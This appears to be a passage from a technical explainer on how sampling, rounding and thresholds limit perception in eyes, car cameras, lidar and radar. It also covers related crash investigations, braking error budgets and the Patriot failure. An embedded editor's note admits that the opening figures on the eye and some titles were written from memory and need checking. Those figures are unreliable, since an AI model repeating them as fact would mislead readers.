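Photon noise limits the eye as it limits a pixel. In *Energy, Quanta, and Vision* (1942), Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne estimated that people need to absorb between 5 and 14 photons to see a faint flash. If an observer needs 6 and a flash supplies 6 on average, the observer sees it only about 55% of the time, because the number absorbed varies randomly. Heat also sets off rods in complete darkness, about once every 160 seconds per rod in monkeys, so the eye has a noise floor. At dusk, the eye gathers more light by adding up photons for about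 a tenth of a second, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.4 metres.

The eye's receptors and the cells next to them pass on smoothly varying voltages, but the million or so fibres of the optic nerve carry all-or-nothing impulses, so the strength of a signal has to be conveyed by their number and timing. A fibre that fires at most 200 times a second can send between 0 and 10 impulses in a twentieth of a second, so their number alone can distinguish only 11 levels, or about 3.5 bits. Their timing can carry more information because they aren't tied to a clock, a feature that event cameras imitate. From recordings of guinea pig retinas, Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006) that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A 12-bit camera with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels produces about 750 million bits a second at 30 frames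 a second, although many of those bits are noise or repetition.

Buridan's principle applies to people as well. Lamport cites two psychological models of how long people take to choose between two answers. In both, the time grows without limit as the stimulus approaches the point where the right answer changes, yet researchers fitted their measurements with curves in which the time stays bounded.

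*Note for the editor: the supplied pages did not cover Goodman, Lewis, Haugeland, Maley's 2011 paper or the eye, so I wrote those passages from memory, and their figures and titles need checking.*

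## What has digitising been shown to cost cameras, lidar and radar?

Experiments have found that sampling too slowly and simplifying the data after conversion clearly harm perception, while rounding in the converter does much less harm. Information can be lost in the physical sensor, in the converter or in later processing, and comparisons of more data with less often change several of these at once.

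### Between one frame and the next

Car cameras typically take 30 to 45 pictures a second, so the gaps between frames are 22 to 33 milliseconds. The delay grows when a detector needs more frames to confirm a half-hidden or badly lit object. Gehrig and Scaramuzza (2024), in *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras*, put this wait at 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.4 to 6.9 metres.

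They tried to fill the gaps with an event camera, which has no frames. As *Experimental Comparison between Event and Global Shutter Cameras* (2021) explains, each pixel compares the logarithm of the current brightness with a stored reference. When the difference passes a preset threshold, the pixel sends out an event with its position, the time to the nearest microsecond and whether the brightness rose or fell. The current brightness then becomes the new reference. An event camera records time more finely than an ordinary camera, but brightness more coarsely.

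An event camera therefore discards information too. It sends nothing about the parts of a scene that stay the same. *EPCNet* (2025), which presents a design that pairs the two kinds of camera, describes this as an advantage because it saves data and power. An event camera also misses changes below its threshold. The dark coat and the road differ by only about 15%, so if the threshold is a 20% change, the coat's edge can move across the road without causing any events except those set off by noise.

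Gehrig and Scaramuzza recorded street traffic with an event camera and a camera that takes 20 frames a second. One neural network processed each frame, and a second updated the result as events arrived during the 50 milliseconds before the next frame. They scored the system by mean average precision, which measures how well a detector finds objects, avoids false detections and places its boxes accurately, on a scale from 0 to 100.

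Without events, the detector could only leave its boxes where the objects had been, and its score fell by 10.8 points after 50 milliseconds. Assuming that each object kept its speed and direction reduced the drop to 6.4 points. With events, the score rose by 0.7 points. Gehrig and Scaramuzza calculate that the pair of cameras has the same delay as a camera running at 5,000 frames per second, but produces about as much data as one running at 45 frames per second.

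Much of the fall in this score comes from boxes that lag behind moving objects, so it should not be read as a count of missed pedestrians. Gehrig and Scaramuzza attribute most of the gain from events to better box placement. They also had to interpolate the true positions between frames, so they left out every object that appeared or disappeared in the gap, as a child running out from behind a van would. For those cases they offer example scenes, in which events reveal a car at the edge of the view before the next frame does.

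A faster ordinary camera would also recover most of the loss. At 30 frames a second the score fell by 6.9 points before the next picture, and at 120 frames a second it fell by only 0.7. In good light, the loss between frames is therefore largely a bandwidth problem, since a camera running at 5,000 frames a second produces 111 times as much data as one running at 45. At dusk, the shortage of light also limits the frame rate. If the coat's 150 electrons took a thirtieth of a second to collect, a camera running at 5,000 frames a second would collect about one per frame.

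Events alone did less well. On a driving benchmark without pictures, the largest version of Gehrig and Scaramuzza's event network scored 32.1, which was 14.6 points below a heavier method built by other researchers. Event cameras capture slow changes poorly, so the combined system relies on its pictures when little moves. *Experimental Comparison between Event and Global Shutter Cameras* came from a team that had tried event cameras in robotics and found them worse than the literature had led them to expect. The team filmed markers on a spinning disc to find out why.

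### Lamps that look dark

Many traffic lights, brake lights and electronic road signs use LEDs that switch on and off too fast for people to notice. A short camera exposure can start and end while the LED is off. For example, a red light might pulse 90 times a second and be on for a tenth of each cycle, or 1.1 milliseconds. On a bright day, a camera might expose each frame for 1 millisecond. That exposure catches some of the pulse only if it starts within a particular 2.1-millisecond stretch of the 11.1-millisecond cycle, so a randomly timed frame shows the lamp as dark about four times in five.

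Waiting for another frame may not help. At 30 frames a second, a lamp that pulses 90 times a second completes exactly three cycles between frames, so every exposure starts at the same point in the cycle. The lamp then looks dark in every frame, or lit in every frame, for as long as the lamp and camera stay synchronised. If the lamp pulsed 91 times a second instead, the recording would show it blinking once a second and dark in about 24 of every 30 frames. This is the same kind of aliasing that turned a 101 Hz tone into a 1 Hz one.

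This loss depends on when the exposure starts and how long it lasts, both of which designers can change. Neither the converter nor a shortage of light causes it. An exposure of 11.1 milliseconds collects the light of one full pulse no matter when it starts. In daylight, however, it also collects 11 times as much light from the rest of the scene, which may fill the pixel. A car at 50 kilometres an hour also moves 15 centimetres while the shutter is open.

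Makers of automotive image sensors avoid saturation in two main ways. Some add a second, much less sensitive photodiode to each pixel and use it for the long exposure. Others split a short exposure into slices. Ten slices of 0.1 milliseconds, spread evenly over the cycle, add up to the same 1 millisecond as before, but one of them always falls within the pulse. The lamp then contributes a steady tenth of what it would if it were always on. That may still be faint next to a sunlit wall, and the slices don't reduce the blur.

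An event camera could record each pulse, but it would also produce a stream of events from every lamp in view. Road authorities could also prevent the problem by running lamps on steady current or pulsing them several thousand times a second. However, car makers can't count on that, and anyone who controls a lamp can time its pulses to suit a particular camera.

### Raw and processed images

A camera's raw file holds one number per pixel, proportional to the light received, usually with 12 or more bits. A processor in the camera then fills in the missing colours, reduces noise, brightens the shadows and rounds the result to 8 bits per colour, usually in the sRGB format. Most detectors are trained on sRGB pictures, so their input has been processed for human viewers.

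The rounding in this step does less harm than the number of bits suggests, because the processor first applies a curve that gives dark tones more levels than equal steps would. An 8-bit converter with equal steps could not separate the coat from the road, but they come out as 43 and 46 if a 12-bit converter measures them and the processor then applies the sRGB curve.

In *Spatial-Frequency Aware for Object Detection in RAW Image* (2025), a detector scored 28.3 on night photographs from a Sony camera with nearly unprocessed raw data and 28.1 with sRGB pictures. On photographs from a Nikon camera, it scored 14.3 with raw data, more than 11 points below its sRGB score. The raw files held at least as much information, because the sRGB pictures were made from them, but the network could use less of it. Raw values from a dark scene crowd together near zero, as the coat and the road do at 0.024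 and 0.027 of full scale. The sRGB curve moves them to 0.167 and 0.180, almost four times as far apart.

Engineers have responded by building a different processing step and training it together with the detector. *Dark-ISP* (2025) reports better detection than earlier methods on three sets of low-light raw images, with a smaller network. *ILLRAW* (2026) likewise recommends adapting raw data directly to detection instead of first reconstructing a picture that looks good to people. These gains show that sRGB processing is not ideal for detectors. They are weaker evidence of how much having only 8 bits harms detection, and *Dark-ISP* points out that some studies of "raw" images had reduced the data to 8 bits before the network received it.

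Extra bits should matter more when a scene contains both glare and deep shadow. *RAWild* (2026) tested its method on driving scenes recorded by day and night at 24 bits per pixel. It shows examples where the method missed fewer objects in dark regions, and drew tighter boxes around small, faint ones, than other learned ways of processing raw data. These examples don't measure what an 8-bit picture would have lost, because the comparison is between methods that all use raw data.

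In a rough calculation, a single curve that spreads the whole 24-bit range over 8 bits in equal percentage steps, as in a logarithmic pixel, has steps of about 6.7%. Steps of that size lose little information from a pixel with 150 electrons, because photon noise already blurs its reading by more than that. For a pixel with 10,000 electrons the noise is only 1%, but a white lorry that differs from a bright sky by 3% would share a level with it a little more than half the time. Cameras reduce this loss by varying the curve across the picture. An engineer testing the value of raw data in daylight should therefore look at faint contrasts in bright areas, which a detection score averaged over ordinary street scenes could easily miss.

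*RAWild* also tests networks on labelling every pixel of a scene. With raw data, the largest network scored 45.5 in normal light, 44.0 with overexposure and 36.5 in low light. The smallest network scored 26.3 even in normal light, so the choice of network affected the score more than the light did. The raw files in this test derive from ordinary photographs, so they can't contain detail that those photographs had already lost.

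Bandwidth is a weak reason to give detectors sRGB pictures, because an uncompressed sRGB picture takes 24 bits per pixel, twice as much as a 12-bit raw file and the same as a 24-bit one. Detectors use sRGB more out of habit, since researchers have spent years collecting and labelling sRGB pictures. Raw values also differ from one camera model to the next.

Compression causes a separate loss that can remove faint detail completely. JPEG, the common format for photographs, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns and rounds the amount of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. Suppose a vertical line one pixel wide is three levels darker than an even background, the same difference as between the coat and the road after processing. No wave pattern in the line has an amount above 4.2. The smallest step for these patterns in the JPEG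 standard's example table is 10, so they all round to zero and the line vanishes. With steps a fifth as large, part of the line always survives. This loss does not affect a detector that reads directly from the sensor, but it does affect a network trained on stored video or a remote operator watching a compressed stream.

### Lidar in fog

A lidar sends out short laser pulses and times their reflections. Fog reflects some of the light early, often more strongly than a car behind it does. Most lidars report only the two or three strongest peaks in each direction and discard the rest of the signal.

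Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this step discards a vehicle's reflection in *Fog-FWL*. Their lidar records the full waveform, which is the number of photons it detects in each of 700 one-nanosecond intervals, each covering 15 centimetres of distance. They placed one to three vehicles 10 to 20 metres from the lidar in an outdoor car park and released artificial fog in front of them. For every laser direction that pointed at a vehicle, they checked whether the vehicle's reflection was among the strongest peaks.

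| Vehicle's reflection, compared with clear air | Among the two strongest peaks | Among the three strongest peaks |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | 79.7% | 87.1% |
| 40% to 70% | 53.4% | 65.8% |
| Below 40% | 25.5% | 34.9% |

A lidar that reports only the strongest peak would have kept the vehicle's peak in 26.4% of directions in the middle group and 11.6% in the last group.

The full waveform would not recover all the missing reflections. Ikeda and colleagues took each vehicle's position from about 100 frames recorded before they released the fog, and they marked that position even where the foggy waveform had no peak within 30 centimetres of it. Some of the reflections counted as discarded may never have stood out from the noise. Suppose each interval around the vehicle's position contains about 20 background photons, with a random variation of about 4.5. A reflection of 15 photons would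 stand out, even if three stronger peaks from the fog kept it off the lidar's list, but a reflection of 2 photons would not. Adding up 25 neighbouring directions would give 50 photons against a variation of about 22, which is still doubtful evidence of a car.

Fog also weakens the light both on the way out and on the way back. If it halves the light every 10 metres, a reflection from a car 20 metres away keeps a sixteenth of its strength, and one from 50 metres keeps about a thousandth. Results for cars 10 to 20 metres away in machine-made fog therefore can't be applied to a motorway.

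The detector can also lose the reflection, regardless of the number of bits. The lidar counts photons with tiny elements that each register one photon and then can't register another for a short period. If light from nearby fog brings an average of λ photons to each element, a fraction 1 − e^(−λ) of the elements fire. With an average of three photons per element, 95% fire, leaving few ready for a reflection that arrives a moment later.

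Ikeda and colleagues have not yet published detection results, so we don't know from their data how many more cars a network would find with the whole waveform. Their lidar measures in 204,800 directions and produces 143 million counts per frame. Keeping only three peaks per direction, each with a distance and a strength, reduces the frame to 1.2 million numbers. Commercial lidars make this reduction internally and don't output the waveform, so car makers usually can't keep more of the signal.

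Reporting only peaks can also remove a thin object in clear air. Suppose a beam 3.5 centimetres wide falls partly on a one-centimetre cable and partly on a wall behind it. The cable returns a weak early peak and the wall a strong later one, so a lidar that reports only the strongest peak gives the distance to the wall. Reporting two peaks reveals the cable only if the wall is far enough behind it. With a 5-nanosecond pulse, reflections from surfaces less than 75 centimetres apart overlap, and a slightly distorted peak in the waveform may be the only sign of the cable.

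### Radar thresholds

In a car's radar, software transforms the converter's output into a radar cube, which lists the reflected power for each combination of distance, direction and speed. A detector then reduces the finely graded measurement in each cell to a yes-or-no decision about whether the cell contains an object or only noise. *The Impact of 2D Segmentation Backbones on Point Cloud Predictions* (2025) defines the point cloud as the cells judged to contain an object.

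The usual rule compares the power in a cell with the average power in the cells around it, and sets the threshold so that noise alone passes with a fixed small probability P. In the standard model, where both the noise and the object's reflection fluctuate at random, an object whose average power is S times that of the noise passes with probability

P^(1/(1 + S)).

With P at one in a million, a car's reflection at 100 times the noise passes the threshold 87% of the time, but a pedestrian's at 10 times the noise passes only 28% of the time. Setting P at one in a thousand raises the pedestrian's chance to 53%, but a cube of a million cells then yields about 1,000 false points per frame instead of one. The rule is also more likely to miss a pedestrian beside a lorry, because the lorry's strong reflection raises the average and therefore the threshold.

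Networks that receive the cube, or the converter's samples, can use weak evidence spread over several neighbouring cells. *Raw High-Definition Radar for Multi-Task Learning* (Rebut, Ouaknine and colleagues, 2022) compared inputs using recordings from city streets, motorways and country roads. One type of detector found about a third of the vehicles when it received points, and about four fifths when it received a map of reflected power by distance and direction. About the same share of its detections were correct in both cases. A lower threshold would probably have narrowed the gap, so the comparison measures the loss from one conventional setting.

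*Accuracy- and Real-Time-Aware 4D Radar Preprocessing for Autonomous Driving Perception Systems* (2026) describes the same loss, in which the radar's internal filtering leaves so few measurements per object that the object's surfaces and edges have gaps. According to *STAR* (2026), point clouds are still used because cubes and raw samples need much more memory and computation, and usually a network built for that kind of data.

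One compromise is to use the fuller data only for training. In *Enhanced 3D Object Detection via Diverse Feature Representations of 4D Radar Tensor* (2025), a "teacher" network learns from dense point clouds, made with a looser threshold, and trains a "student" network that receives only sparse point clouds once deployed. The student may learn to interpret those points better, but it cannot detect a pedestrian who produced none of them.

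### What crash investigators attribute to sensing

The main US investigation of crashes in poor visibility concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and needs constant supervision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened a preliminary inquiry in October 2024. On 18 March 2026, it replaced the inquiry with a more detailed engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

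The suspected defect is that the software does not detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver in time. Tesla introduced this software when it began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne particles, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In further crashes identified through Tesla's answers, the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update to the software might have affected three of the nine crashes.

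NHTSA thus attributes the loss of performance to the cameras' view, and the failure to recognise that loss to the software. It does not attribute any crash to sampling or rounding. The closest it comes is asking about "direct photon counting", which Tesla said in April 2025 eliminates the effect of glare. This appears to mean that the network receives raw sensor values instead of processed pictures. That could preserve contrast that processing would remove, but it could not recover information lost when pixels saturate or fog scatters light away.

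In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla to describe photon counting in technical terms, provide its tests of the method in poor visibility and assess whether it would have helped in each crash. NHTSA also asks how far the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and requests everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". It asks about a 2024 change that turned the warning of degraded performance from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to complete eight of its answers, including those on photon counting and the radar document.

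The analysis was still open after a Tesla hit a parked patrol car at a closed section of a California motorway on 13 October, Digital Trends reported in *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with the system on. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was on or that poor visibility contributed. By early December 2026, the analysis had not led to a recall.

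In two fatal crashes in 2024, cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, hit stationary vehicles. Neither the driver nor the system braked or steered in the last moments of either crash, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026), the federal body that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB concluded that drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes. It also listed drunk driving, weak driver monitoring and flaws in Ford's implementation of the system as safety issues.

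In a separate investigation, NHTSA noted that BlueCruise may perform worse in poor light. It also found that Ford had designed the cruise control not to respond to reported stationary objects at approach speeds of 62 miles an hour or more, apparently to avoid false alarms about objects far ahead. At those speeds, a sharper or more finely quantised record of a stopped car would not have made the cruise control brake.

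## Can the loss be bounded when nobody is attacking?

Engineers can usually bound the loss when nobody is attacking, because they can measure the sensor and know roughly how fast things move. They make an error budget by listing every source of error, setting a limit on each and adding up the limits. The total is the smallest safe margin, provided the assumptions behind each limit are true.

### A budget for braking

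Suppose a car that travels at up to 40 m/s (144 km/h) measures its distance to a stationary obstacle every 50 milliseconds and rounds it to the nearest 0.1 metres. If it brakes at 7 m/s², it needs up to 40²/(2 × 7) = 114.3 metres to stop. It has to start braking before the gap is shorter than that, but its latest reading can be wrong or out of date.

The gap can shrink by up to 40 × 0.05 = 2 metres between readings. This is the earlier rate-of-change bound, LT. Rounding adds at most half a step, or 0.05 metres. Suppose the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the engineer allows for five standard deviations, and the brakes take effect 0.1 seconds after the measurement.

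| Source of error | Assumed limit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Time between readings | 50 ms at 40 m/s | 2.00 m |
| Rounding | Half of a 0.1 m step | 0.05 m |
| Noise | Five standard deviations of 0.1 m | 0.50 m |
| Delay | 0.1 s at 40 m/s | 4.00 m |
| Total | | 6.55 m |

The car should brake whenever the reading is below 114.3 + 6.55 metres, so at 120.8 metres or less. If the reading is 120.9, the true gap was at least 120.35 metres when the sensor measured it. The brakes can respond to the next reading 0.15 seconds after that measurement, by which time the car has covered at most 6 metres. That leaves at least 114.35 metres, just over the 114.3 required.

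Sampling adds 40 times as much distance to this car's margin as rounding does. A converter with infinitely many bits would shorten the margin by less than 1%, while doubling the number of readings would shorten it by 15%. The car would do slightly better with coarser, more frequent readings at the same bit rate. Steps of 0.1 metres over a range of about 205 metres need 11 bits per reading, or 220 bits a second at 20 readings a second. With steps of 0.4 metres, each reading would need only 9 bits, so the same bit rate would allow about 24 readings a second, and the first two rows of the table would add up to 1.84 metres instead of 2.05.

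The largest item, the delay, does not come from digitising, because an analogue controller that took 0.1 seconds to act would need the same 4 metres.

Rounding matters more if the software calculates speed by subtracting one distance from the next. Each reading may be off by 0.05 metres, so their difference may be off by 0.1 metres, which over 50 milliseconds makes an error of up to 2 m/s. With noise included, the error could reach 22 m/s, making the estimate useless. Software can compare readings that are further apart in time, but then the speed it calculates is older. Radar avoids the problem because it measures speed directly, from the change in frequency of the reflected wave.

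Adding up the worst cases is a little cautious for rounding and noise, which are unlikely to reach their limits together. Here the rounding step equals the noise's standard deviation, so rounding increases the random error by about 4%, and a combined allowance of 0.52 metres could cover both, instead of 0.55. The engineer still has to add the effects of the time between readings and the delay in full, because both are largest when the car is fastest.

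The delay is also hard to limit. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), a survey of open timing problems in such systems, points out that engineers must bound the total time from sensor to brake even when every component meets its own deadline. A result that just misses the start of the next component's cycle has to wait for the following cycle. If a computation normally takes 60 milliseconds but very occasionally takes 300, planning for the average is unsafe, and planning for the longest time adds many metres to the safety margin on every journey. The survey recommends stating the probability of each delay and having a fail-safe manoeuvre ready for the rare cases that exceed the limit.

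### What a wider margin costs

A larger margin makes the car safer against errors in its readings but also makes it brake unnecessarily. At 40 m/s, the car covers a margin of 6.55 metres in about a sixth of a second. At 5 m/s, it needs 1.8 metres to stop, and the same margin would halt it about 6 metres behind the next car in a queue. An engineer would recalculate the budget for the lower speed, which gives 1.3 metres.

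*When and How Severely* (2026), a study of driving systems based on AI models that turn images and language into actions, found a similar problem with a single limit on sensor noise. It reports that a limit shared by all six driving scenarios was too strict in four of them, and proposes a separate limit for each. It also recommends limiting how often errors are severe, because two disturbances can cause the same average error in the car's path while one causes mostly minor errors and the other mostly dangerous ones.

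Needless braking can cause a crash if another car is close behind. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures both false and missed obstacles in terms of braking. For a false obstacle, it multiplies the average deceleration by the time the error lasts, so half a second of braking at 4 m/s² scores 2 m/s. For a missed obstacle, it calculates the deceleration needed to avoid a collision. A car travelling at 20 m/s that detects a stationary obstacle 50 metres ahead, and reacts in 0.1 seconds, has to brake at 4.2 m/s². If it detects the obstacle one second later, it has to brake at 7.1 m/s², slightly more than the brakes in this example can manage.

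These figures don't show how many false alarms are acceptable for each avoided collision. Ford gave one answer when it decided to ignore reported stationary objects at high approach speeds.

### Checking the assumptions

The budget holds only while four conditions do.

| Condition | What happens otherwise | How an engineer can check |
|---|---|---|
| A filter removes fast variations before sampling | A vibration can appear as a steady error | Feed in test signals above half the sampling rate and measure what gets through |
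| The signal stays within the sensor's range | The reading gives only a minimum, and the half-step limit no longer applies | Test beyond the expected extremes, and confirm that the software reacts correctly to saturation |
| The gap shrinks by at most 40 m/s | The allowances for sampling and delay are too small | Limit the car's own speed and measure how fast other traffic moves |
| The noise is no worse than assumed | Large errors occur more often than planned | Record for long periods in heat, cold and rain, and with aged sensors |

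Engineers can test the filter thoroughly in a laboratory, but the limit on closing speed is less certain because it depends on other road users, such as oncoming cars.

The standard deviation of the noise alone doesn't determine how often large errors occur. If the noise is Gaussian, about one reading in 3.5 million is more than five standard deviations too long, which at 20 readings a second happens about once in 48 hours of driving. If the noise has the same standard deviation but a tail that falls off exponentially, an error of that size occurs about every two minutes. A short test could easily fail to distinguish the two.

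Some errors don't behave like noise. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a perception system's output as the true state of the world plus an error, and lists sudden random jumps among the common errors, along with noise and a bounded bias. The braking budget covers noise and could cover a bounded bias with one more row, but it has no row for a detector that abruptly loses the car ahead. The framework proposed in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) requires engineers to identify every significant uncertainty and define it mathematically, and its validation always assumes the largest error within the stated limits. That is good practice, but it can't protect against an uncertainty that nobody has identified.

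The main standard for this kind of problem in cars is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design or performance isn't good enough. Other standards cover cyberattacks and faults such as a broken component. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that ISO 21448 deals with incomplete requirements and technical limitations, including the limited range and noisy information of any system that senses the outside world. A converter with steps too coarse for its task would be such a limitation.

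The 2022 edition includes a section on verifying sensors. A forerunner, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), lists the characteristics to verify: range, precision, resolution, timing, bandwidth and signal-to-noise ratio, which are nearly the same quantities as in the braking budget. The list gives no minimum values, so the manufacturer has to work out what its own function needs. The 2019 document also suggests feeding in signals likely to trigger dangerous behaviour, and testing in cold, damp and poor visibility. Its examples of difficult conditions include a heavy woollen coat, which can impair ultrasonic sensors.

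In another of its examples, an emergency braking system with radar may mistake a manhole cover or a drinks can for an obstacle. The remedy is to limit how hard or how long the car brakes. After testing, the manufacturer has removed every known false alarm except the one for a moving can, and accepts this remaining false alarm because moving cans are very rare.

Under ISO's 2019 document, however, a hazard can be unacceptable despite a low average rate if it affects a particular vehicle systematically, as when one structure always makes the car brake too hard. Sampling can cause this kind of hazard, for example when a pulsing lamp and a camera stay synchronised and the lamp looks dark in every frame.

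For cameras, the professional body IEEE (2025) has published a *Standard for Automotive System Image Quality*, with tests of noise, dynamic range, contrast, flicker and flare. Engineers can use them to check whether an LED disappears between exposures or a headlight hides the area around it. According to *A review of IEEE P2020 noise metrics* (2022), the draft standard adapted existing camera noise tests to cars by allowing for fisheye lenses, a wider range of temperatures, near-infrared imaging and scenes with extreme contrast, which cameras may record in 16 to 32 bits. The tests measure image quality, and the car maker still has to show that the quality is good enough for braking.

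*Choosing an Analogue to Digital Converter with Data Safety in Mind* (2024) examines how to choose a converter for a safety-critical system. It simulated a steady 2.5-volt signal with Gaussian noise of 0.01 volts, read by a converter with a 5-volt range. It concluded that the best number of levels depends on the standard error of the measurement, the uncertainty that remains after averaging repeated readings.

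An 8-bit converter with a 5-volt range has steps of 0.0195 volts, about twice the noise. Calculating the noise directly from the rounded readings overestimates it by about 15%, and the study used a statistical model to estimate it more accurately. At 10 bits the overestimate is only about 1%. At 7 bits, the average of the readings can be wrong by about 0.003 volts however many readings the system takes, because the noise is too small to act as good dither. An engineer who averages nine readings to reduce the standard error to 0.003 volts would gain little from further readings with a 7-bit converter, and should use one with more bits.

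This simulation used a constant voltage, so it is relevant to how precisely a system can measure something steady, such as a temperature or pressure. It didn't test signals that change quickly or exceed the range, which is where digitising errors are largest.

### How many bits control requires

If a car misjudges the gap ahead by a metre and nobody brakes, its estimate is still wrong by about a metre a moment later. In an unstable system, errors grow. For example, a broom balanced upright on a hand falls faster the further it tilts, so whoever balances it needs new information at or above some minimum rate.

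The data-rate theorem gives that minimum. Suppose the system has several independent parts that grow, by factors of a₁, a₂ and so on between samples. A controller can keep it stable only if the link from the sensor carries

R > log₂ a₁ + log₂ a₂ + …

bits per sample. Parts that shrink by themselves add nothing to the sum. As *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) recounts, several researchers proved versions of this, first for linear systems without noise and then for noisy ones. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product, so *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) can describe the minimum as depending only on the product of the growth factors. A system with factors of 2 and 3 needs as many bits as one with a single factor of 6, about 2.6 per sample.

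Suppose a pole's tilt doubles between samples, and the controller has narrowed the tilt to a range 2 degrees wide. By the next sample, that range has grown to 4 degrees. One bit can identify which half contains the tilt, which brings the range back to 2 degrees. But any gust of wind adds uncertainty that one bit per sample can never remove, so the controller needs more than one.

Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) showed in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that, for a growth factor of a, a converter that sends the same number of bits every time needs a minimum number of levels equal to the whole-number part of a, plus one. Any factor below 2 therefore needs only two levels, or one bit. An error that doubles needs three levels, or about 1.6 bits, but if the number of bits can vary from sample to sample, an average of just over one is enough.

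Stability doesn't mean accuracy, though. If each disturbance is at most B and the controller uses one bit, the best limit it can guarantee on the error is

B / (1 − a/2).

With disturbances of up to 1 centimetre, the limit is 4 centimetres for a growth factor of 1.5 and 20 centimetres for 1.9. It grows without bound as the factor approaches 2.

Sampling faster doesn't reduce the number of bits needed per second. For a weight on top of a light pole one metre long, the tilt doubles about every 0.22 seconds, so the controller needs at least 4.5 bits a second to keep it upright. If the sensor takes twice as many readings, the tilt grows less between them and each reading needs half as many bits. Only bits that carry information about the tilt count towards this minimum, so a camera whose view of the pole is blocked supplies none.

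Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so a disturbance will eventually push the system far outside any fixed range. Kostina and colleagues cite a proof by Nair and Evans that a converter with a fixed range therefore fails, however many bits it has. The one-bit method that Kostina and colleagues propose copes by changing the range. Usually the bit indicates which side of upright the pole is on, but from time to time it indicates whether the tilt is still within the expected limits. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and keeps widening the limits until the bit shows that the tilt is inside them. Then it resumes control and narrows the limits again.

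This keeps the error bounded on average but gives no worst-case bound, and a real pole might have hit the floor before the controller found it. Schiaparelli's software had no comparable way to search for the true rotation rate once its rotation sensor saturated.

*Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints* (2026) presents a method for systems with unknown disturbances, and acknowledges that this method and similar ones generally need a higher data rate than the theoretical minimum. The theorem hardly matters for the braking car, because an error in the gap has a growth factor of 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the error budget sets the limit.

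### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery that should have engaged it did not fire. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the GAO, which investigates government programmes for the US Congress, attributed the failure to an accumulated rounding error.

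When a Patriot radar detects a possible missile, its software predicts where the missile will be next, and the radar searches only that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time since the last detection. The system's clock counted time exactly, as a whole number of tenths of a second. To convert the count into seconds, the software multiplied it by 0.1, a number with no finite binary form, just as a third has no finite decimal form. The computer's 24-bit version of 0.1 was too small by about one part in a million.

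That error grew with the time since anyone had last restarted the system. The figures are from the GAO.

| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

At about 20 hours the missile would be outside the gate, and the battery had been running for more than 100. (The shifts correspond to a missile travelling at 2,000 m/s. At the speed the GAO gives for a Scud, about 1,680 m/s, the last one would be 575 metres, which is still far too much.)

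The error should have cancelled out. To predict where the missile would be, the software needed the time between two radar pulses, and subtracting one slow clock time from another gives almost exactly the right answer. For pulses a second apart, the error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than 2 millimetres. Robert Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) explains why the error remained. The army had modified the software, which was about 20 years old, to deal with missiles much faster than its intended targets. One modification added a more accurate way of converting the clock time, but the programmers inserted it in only some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The software then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the full error of 0.3433 seconds.

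The partial improvement in accuracy therefore made the system worse, because the battery would not have had this problem if both times had been equally inaccurate.

An error budget would have revealed the danger, because the error is proportional to running time. The designers had expected a Patriot to operate for only a few hours in one place. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after 8 hours. Extrapolating linearly, the GAO found that the shift would reach 50%, at which tracking fails, after 20 hours. Army officials did not make that calculation. They assumed that other users didn't run their systems for as long as the Israelis did, and on 21 February they warned of "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software arrived in Dhahran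 on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The accident is good evidence that rounding can matter to safety, but the rounding was in a constant, not in a converter. Nothing in the radar signal was lost, and the clock's count was exact. Eight more bits in the constant would have reduced the error after 100 hours to about a thousandth of a second. A clock that counted eighths of a second would have had no such error, because binary can represent an eighth exactly. It is also uncertain whether the soldiers would have lived without the error, since Skeel noted serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

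### Qantas flight 72

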